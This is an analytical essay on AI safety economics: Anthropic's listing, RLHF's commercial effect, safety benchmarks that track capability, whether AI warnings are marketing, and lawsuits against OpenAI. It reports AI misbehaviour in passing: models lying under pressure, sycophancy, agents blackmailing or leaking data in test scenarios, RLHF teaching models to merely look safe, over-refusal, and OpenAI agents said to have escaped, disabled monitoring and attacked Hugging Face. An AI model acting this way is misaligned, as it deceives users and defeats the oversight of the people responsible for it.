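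The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed just above $97. Investors had apparently read the warnings, or at least could have, and bought anyway. They may have admired the company's caution, expected it to have little effect, or simply wanted shares in a company whose revenue was growing very fast.

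### The rise on 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced the training delay, and Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to WSOC-TV. The rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, assuming about 18 billion shares, the number implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation. That gain seems too large to be explained by a six-week delay in starting a training run, so it is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

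Anthropic also joined MSCI's global share indexes that day. MSCI had said it would add the company as of the close on 30 November, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports. Funds that copy an index have to buy its new members whatever they think of them, usually close to the time of the change. Only about 6% of Anthropic's shares were available to trade, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq*, so these orders could have moved the price a lot.

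Index buying may not explain the whole rise either. MSCI had announced the change ten days earlier, and traders could have bought shares in advance to sell to the funds. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

To isolate the effect of an announcement on a share price, economists take the actual change and subtract the change they would have expected without the announcement. This requires a record of how the share normally moves, and 30 November was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading. The price was also volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that it fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, after rising 8.3% that day.

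Investors also knew about the training delay from the October prospectus. The pause in general releases was newer, and any effect it had on expected sales should have been negative. A better test would cover several safety announcements by several listed developers, on days without index changes. That isn't possible yet, because Anthropic has only just listed and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

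## Does safety research reduce danger or improve the product?

Much safety research improves the product, and some of it also reduces danger. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers showed in 2017 that it could work on complex tasks, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF's effect on danger is harder to establish, partly because many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is.

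### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well a program is doing. In a video game, the score can be the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a properly cleaned table. A program that maximises a poor formula may do something its designers never wanted, which was already a common worry about advanced AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried to learn the reward from people instead.

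The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which behaviour they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the program then practised whatever earned a high predicted reward. The method assumes that someone comparing clips A and B will prefer A with probability

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

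where *r* is the total predicted reward for a clip. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. People kept rating new clips during training, which helped stop the program from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of 40 hired contractors. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that people had written. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored higher. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, far less data than pretraining.

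Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks such as summarising a text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

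InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, but it was also good product research. Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's models, and nearly half asked for a piece of writing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data (OpenAI, 2022). It credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. It also admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. The model had therefore learned to write longer answers even when the extra length didn't improve them.

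### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge what a model does and train it accordingly. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this would need too much expensive human judgement, so they had little interest in the harder problems that come later, such as supervising a model whose work people can't check. He argued that a working basic version made those problems easier to study. He added that RLHF research counts as alignment research only if it addresses a real failure.

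Christiano accepted that RLHF made AI more useful, but thought it had little effect on the pace of progress. He argued that other people would have developed it eventually, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

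Oliver Habryka, the main critic in the comments, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. ChatGPT came out about two and a half years after GPT-3, and the only other developer with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff.

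Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. He said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it much easier to use, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. In the comments below the post, Christiano said he could probably accept that figure, and guessed that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

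The evidence on imitation favours Habryka. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version trained only to imitate good answers, though this doesn't show how much better its answers were. Christiano cited a smaller difference between two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, only the second of which used full RLHF. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reports that the earlier model had also trained on highly scored answers, so the comparison leaves out part of what human ratings contributed. RLHF probably mattered more to the first good chatbots than Christiano's post suggested. Still, given how well it worked, a rival would quite possibly have developed it within a year or two.

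Critics also argued that RLHF hides problems. Raters can only mark down the faults they notice, so a model may learn to look well behaved while remaining dangerous. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors. This gives researchers a good reason to use RLHF, but customers may still take a polite answer as evidence that the model is safe.

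### What safety tests measure

Safetywashing can be hard to detect because a safer model and a more capable one may both get higher scores on a safety test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to separate the two. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, which are standard tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that each benchmark had the same average and spread, then used a method called principal component analysis to find the weighted total that best captured the differences between models. If *B*(*i*, *j*) is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*, and *w*(*j*) is that benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is

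*w*(1) × *B*(*i*, 1) + *w*(2) × *B*(*i*, 2) + … + *w*(12) × *B*(*i*, 12)

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Alibaba model to 4.85 for a large model from the French company Mistral.

The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order, with the most capable model last on safety. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

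| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from users | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
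| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its results on these simply by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress in safety. However, the proportion depends partly on which benchmarks the study selected. That half includes GPQA, a graduate-level science exam that most people would call a capability test, though some researchers use it to study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

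A safety measure can also end up measuring capability, depending on its formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, combines calibration error with a second term, which in this example is the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more knowledgeable model looks better calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had only 20.1%. Calibration error was also worse on average in chat models than in the base models they came from, so training for conversation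 does not improve every safety property.

The biology result in the table needs careful interpretation because WMDP safety scores track capability as closely as ETHICS scores do, but in the opposite direction. A more capable model gets a worse safety score on WMDP because it knows more about everything, including dangerous viruses. The benchmark is therefore of little use for safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. Companies may want to look responsible. The other two ways don't require a company with something to sell. People may assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be about safety, and researchers may describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, which becomes more tempting as philanthropists put more money into the field.

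A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that invents fewer medical facts is safer for patients whether its developer hired alignment researchers or bought more chips. The correlation is more useful for deciding where extra research would help. If larger models become more truthful anyway, a charity with a limited budget may do more good by working on sycophancy, which gets worse as models grow. A correlation across models also can't show that a particular technique failed, because the technique may still make a given model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues accept comparisons of the same model with and without a technique, but warn that people tend to stop making them once a benchmark becomes popular.

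### Later tests

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believed, then gave it a reason to lie, for example by asking for a press statement that needed a false claim. An answer counted as a lie only if it contradicted the model's belief, so sincere mistakes were excluded. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. The proportion of lies varied by developer, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2.

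A capable model can still be honest. In a similar test, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85.4% for accuracy and 93.5% for honesty. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored more than eight points higher for accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter version, but their honesty scores were almost the same. Size alone did not make these models more honest, so Anthropic's training methods probably explain part of Claude's honesty score.

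In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed the 2024 study. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks in their own category. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In BBQ, a popular bias test, a model might be told only that Maria and John both go to the gym, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

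Refusal was an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and neither tendency simply followed capability. A developer therefore can't expect a larger model to solve this problem.

Results for agents, which carry out tasks with tools, are less settled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks but were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The second relationship weakened from a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. Both changes show that small samples can easily mislead. Among models with similar knowledge, safety still differed by developer, which suggests that a company's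 choices affect safety.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a safety score can be a poor measure of safety. In one test, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known, predefined risks and just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A better score on most of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

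### Which harms do companies study in public?

Published research gives another indication of whose problems safety work addresses. Strauss and colleagues compared papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those from six American universities. They split credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure the companies wrote 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers received more citations, about 120,000 compared with 79,000. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

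The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to harms that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and manipulation. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities' matched. The companies had six papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with its bots.

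Companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and coding errors, compared with the universities' 28, but only eight on misinformation, compared with the universities' 53. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact or writes broken code, but most of the harm from misinformation falls on society. The numbers are small, but this is the pattern one would expect if commercial interests influence what companies study.

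Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief, common among people worried about extinction, that the main danger comes from the model itself. That belief would lead researchers to study models before release even if they cared nothing about profit, and counting papers can't distinguish that belief from a profit motive. The universities neglected these harms almost as much even though they had no chatbot to sell, perhaps because the companies hold most of the data on how people use the products.

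The count also leaves out anything that companies study privately, and a keyword search misses papers that use different words. The data seem to omit the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, so they understate OpenAI's influence. The data end in March 2025, before the large increase in funding for outside safety research.

### Would a company pay for it anyway?

One way to test whether safety research serves commerce is to ask what a company would fund if it cared only about profit. This tests the company's motives, but research funded for profit can still reduce danger, and research funded out of concern about danger can fail.

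Today, an AI company would certainly pay for research on instruction following for commercial reasons alone. The commercial case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is now used to train models to follow instructions, was much less obvious in 2017, when its main achievements were simulated backflips and playing old Atari games. Concern about misaligned AI probably led to RLHF being developed sooner, and companies then had strong commercial reasons to continue the work.

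The company would probably fund some interpretability as well. Engineers who can see why a model makes a particular mistake may be able to fix it faster, and a bank may want to know why a model rejected a loan. The company would have much less reason to look for signs that a model registers its own action as a transgression, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A customer will notice that an agent deleted the wrong files, but won't see its internal activity. Such a finding could even hurt the company in court by showing that it knew about the problem. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks, so outsiders can't check in the same way whether progress in the field goes beyond general capability.

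The commercial value of testing for dangerous capabilities depends on the capability. A company would measure hacking ability for purely commercial reasons, because a model that can find security flaws is valuable to people who fix them. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does little to improve the product, and a bad result can delay a launch. A company that cared only about profit would still run some of these tests to comply with the law or protect itself from lawsuits, but it would choose the cheapest ones that sufficed. Spending on slow, expensive biology tests that no law requires is therefore better evidence of concern about safety than spending the same amount on instruction following.

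## Are warnings about AI a form of marketing?

A warning that AI is dangerous can also advertise how powerful it is, and some companies have probably gained from such warnings. It is much harder to show that they give the warnings for commercial gain, and a warning that makes money can still be true. Meanwhile, at least 11 American states are suing OpenAI, and most of them accuse it of telling customers that ChatGPT was safer than it was.

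### The argument and its versions

The strongest form of the marketing argument has three premises. People who hear that a technology could end civilisation infer that it is extremely powerful. Investors and customers pay more for powerful technology. And the people who run AI companies know this, since raising money is a large part of their job. If all three are true, a developer has a reason to talk about catastrophe even if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

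Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could seem more powerful than something that can kill everyone. He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying and thinks the risks can be real too.

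In her April 2026 Straits Times column, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suspects something more deliberate and describes a second way for warnings to help sales. Studies going back to the 1940s have found that an argument persuades people more when the speaker admits its weaknesses, especially if the audience is educated or sceptical. A company that volunteers the dangers of its product seems honest, so people may also believe what it says about the product's abilities. Olson points out that Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview while preparing to sell shares, though she concedes that, without access to the model, it is hard to judge how much the company exaggerated.

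Sam Altman made the most pointed accusation when he called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then selling them a shelter. By this account, customers pay more for protection from the danger than for the power behind it. But Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and he himself warned of "existential risk" in 2023. Soon after his remark, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, according to Fast Company. OpenAI may have done so because it had found the same danger or because it had seen that the marketing worked.

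Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, is more concerned with critics than with companies. In 2021 he introduced the term "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around a technology. A campaigner who loathes AI companies may still repeat their boasts by warning of an all-powerful AI. The paper warns that laws could then target imaginary abilities and miss the harm from products that don't work. Its example is "emotion AI", software that is supposed to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation until advocates drew attention to the harm the software was already doing.

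### Benefit, motive and truth

The marketing argument can involve three claims: that warnings benefit companies, that companies give them for that reason, and that the warnings are false. Serazio makes only the first, while Olson also suspects a commercial motive and doubts the predictions of mass job losses. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, smoke alarm makers benefit from fear of fire, and some may exaggerate the danger to sell more alarms, but the danger is still real.

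There is a fairly good case that warnings about AI can benefit technology companies. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that talk of existential risk can make their products seem sophisticated, encourage investment and draw attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance. The paper adds that academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests in this way without meaning to. This argument concerns effects, so it would hold even if every speaker were sincere.

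The benefit also depends on the type of warning, because not every dangerous product is impressive. A security team might well want a model that can break into computers, but nobody wants a model because it deletes files or gives bad medical advice. A company that chose its warnings for their sales value would therefore talk a lot about hacking and superintelligence, and very little about ordinary failures. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face showed that the agents were very capable, but also that the company had lost control of them.

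A commercial motive does affect how much a warning should count as evidence. Take someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. A company with nothing to gain might issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 10% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the warning should then raise the estimate to 67%:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

A company that profits from warnings might issue one 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 60% of the time if it isn't. The same calculation then gives 27%:

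(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

The motive makes the warning much less informative, but it is no reason to put the danger below the original 20%. Someone would have to examine the model to justify a lower estimate. Epoch AI's review of Mythos found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. That review is much better evidence about whether Anthropic's warning was true than the date of Anthropic's share sale.

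### Do companies warn in order to sell?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that critics of the focus on extinction mostly make their case in the media, and that hardly any scholars have developed it rigorously. But if companies warn about AI in order to sell it, they should warn more when they are raising money and sound less worried in private. People with nothing to sell should also have less reason to agree with them.

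The timing of these warnings is weak evidence that they are marketing, because frontier developers raise money so often that most of their warnings come shortly before a deal. Anthropic announced the restrictions on Mythos about seven months before it listed its shares, and Amodei called for a slowdown about two months before the listing. But if a company raised money every eight months, and critics suspected any warning in the four months beforehand, half of its warnings would look suspicious even if it issued them at random. A fair test would compare how often a company issues warnings in those months with how often it does so the rest of the time. Neither Serazio nor Olson attempts this.

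Some of the timing is also evidence against the idea that the warnings are marketing. thezvi thought Anthropic's prospectus, the document the company was using to sell its shares, played down the danger. Olson herself writes that Altman's talk of extinction has gone out of fashion, and that he and his peers now talk more about jobs and cybersecurity. If fear of extinction were the best way to raise money, it would be odd for OpenAI's chief executive to say less about it as the company's costs grew.

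Several founders were also worried about AI before they had companies to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing AI accidents. They can't have invented these views to sell products that did not exist yet, though a sincere belief can become commercially useful later, and the person who holds it may then repeat it more often.

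*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a weaker version of this reply. It argues that the accusation against Elon Musk "falls flat" because he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first made the accusation. But the accusation's merit depends on whether Musk had anything to gain when he donated, not on when critics made it. The size of the donation is better evidence in his favor, because giving $10 million costs much more than making a speech.

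There is little direct evidence of what executives say in private. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Coxon was publicly attacking Anthropic at the time and had little reason to promote its products. This is one person's account of what colleagues believe, but it contradicts the cynical view.

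A company's conduct is only a rough guide to what it believes. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of apparent contradictions kept by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Amodei's statement that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying to weaken the enforcement of safety standards in California. The contrast is awkward for Anthropic, but a company can believe in a danger and still dislike a particular bill or care about money as well. Amodei also later supported California's SB 53.

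The marketing explanation is weakest for warnings from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and became one of the best-known people warning about AI. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence are presumably not trying to sell it. Bill Gates has said that AI could "drive events that cause a billion deaths" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), but his warning is weaker evidence against the marketing explanation because he co-founded Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

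Independent experts also disagree with one another. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, questioned in June 2023 how much attention worries about extinction deserve. The support of people like Hinton shows that the companies didn't simply make up the danger, but it doesn't settle how large the danger is. The most likely explanation for the warnings is that the founders mostly believe them and also know that some are good for business.

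### Investors, businesses and everyone else

Warnings about AI may work poorly as marketing. Fast Company argues that AI companies are hurting their own brands by reminding people at every launch how the technology could ruin their lives. It contrasts them with Apple, which did not dwell on the iPhone's possible effects on attention spans when introducing it.

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) thinks the effect of Anthropic's warnings depends on the audience. Engineers, business customers and investors take them as a sign of diligence, while the general public hears that AI is unsafe. Airlines learned to avoid this problem early. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash. Anthropic, by contrast, ran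 a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and included rows of tombstones. Altman said he had thought the advertisement was satire.

Amodei denies that executives' warnings caused the public's distrust. Gioino reports that he blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Opinion surveys can't easily show whether the warnings caused the distrust, because people were also worrying about jobs, electricity bills and schoolwork over the same period. Neither Gioino nor Fast Company separates the effect of the warnings from that of other causes.

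Even if warnings damaged the industry, one company could still have a commercial motive for making them. If a warning makes everyone trust AI a little less but makes businesses trust Anthropic more than its rivals, Anthropic could still benefit, particularly because it sells mainly to businesses. The argument is much less convincing for products aimed at the public. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. If companies thought fear sold chatbots to ordinary people, they would presumably have put more of it in their advertising.

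### Safety claims in court

American law generally tolerates puffery, a vague boast like "the world's best coffee" that no sensible buyer takes as fact. It is stricter about specific claims that buyers rely on. "We take safety seriously" is close to puffery, while "we monitor every test" is a specific claim that is either true or false. The usual tests for lawful marketing also apply to AI, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2025). Investors have also filed AI-related securities cases, with a Stanford database recording seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025.

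Florida brought the first state case against OpenAI in June 2026. Among other things, it asked the court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight coordinated, and large parts of their complaints are identical, but each sued in its own courts. The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

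The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states regard OpenAI's former non-profit status, its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the age ratings on its app as part of a façade of safety. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing and self-improving models until there are more safeguards.

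OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* adds that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer.

In these suits, the states accuse OpenAI of winning customers by calling its product safe, which is nearly the opposite of Serazio and Olson's argument that the industry attracts money by calling AI dangerous. A company could do both, by telling investors that AI might transform or destroy the world and telling parents that the chatbot is fine for a 13-year-old. But states are citing the warnings of OpenAI's leaders as evidence against the company. Arkansas argues that OpenAI knew its products needed meaningful safeguards,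 partly because its leaders had "publicly acknowledged the risks". Oregon, which sued for at least $2 billion on 17 November, quotes Altman's worry that young people rely on ChatGPT too much, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the company assured the public that it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. That assurance is more specific than a general promise of safety, so it should be easier to prove or disprove. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames the company's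 decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. On this view, a dramatic warning can serve as an excuse, because it makes a company's carelessness sound like a problem with the technology. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

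Legal liability for false reassurance gives companies a reason to test their products properly or to promise less. But it can also lead them to disclose less, because their disclosures can be used against them in lawsuits. California's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring. Laws that require incident reports, such as SB 53, reduce this problem because they leave companies less choice about what to reveal.

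The eight October suits are less than two months old, and no court has yet tested their allegations at trial. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that the states used existing consumer laws without waiting for federal AI rules. Florida has also asked for an injunction to halt OpenAI's technology development while its case continues.

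The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, it had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that by 15 October the FTC had sent both companies subpoenas for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. It also plans to seek testimony from their top executives. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company broke the law. If its investigation or the states' lawsuits make internal messages public, those messages could be much better evidence of whether executives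 believe their own warnings.

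## Do safety rules protect large companies from competition?

Safety rules can protect large companies when compliance costs a small firm as much as a large one, or when a rule requires something that some developers can't do at any price. Since 2023, critics have accused AI developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage. But most of the large developers and their investors have worked harder to avoid strict rules than to obtain them. Anthropic is the main exception. It first backed rules that it could largely meet already, and in 2026 it started asking for stricter ones.

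### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed American regulations in the 1970s. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he concluded that companies often want protection from competition, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while appearing to serve only the public. Producers sought such rules as early as the thirteenth century, when London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to match the London dimensions.

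Yandle's best-known example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators like it because it is easy to administer.

The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are insincere or mistaken about alcohol. A law can do a lot of good while enriching people who support it for bad reasons. But its commercial supporters may influence the details, such as whether the police also pursue bootleggers on Sundays.

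### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a company might prefer this strategy to a price war. A company that sells at a loss to ruin a competitor gives up profit now and has to hope to recover it later. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because a competitor with higher costs produces less and the dominant company can then charge more or sell more. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

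In their model, one large firm competes with many small ones. Suppose a rule adds *m* to what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit. If the large firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by about

*m* / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *σ*) × *s*))

where *σ* is the large firm's market share, and *d* and *s* measure how strongly buyers and small firms respond to the price. If the large firm has half the market and *d* and *s* are both 1, the price rises by a third of *m*. A rule that adds $3 a unit to the small firms' costs is then profitable for the large firm if it adds less than $1 to its own average cost.

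Many AI safety duties, such as writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor, impose fixed costs, which don't rise with sales. These costs reduce competition mainly by making small firms close or never start. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that earlier theory focused on costs that vary with output, and examine when a firm can also profit from raising its rivals' fixed costs.

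Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, and that each makes a 20% profit before paying it.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 million | $30 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 40% | 0.07% |
| Profit before the rule | $10 million | $6 billion |
| Profit after the rule | Loss of $10 million | $5.98 billion |

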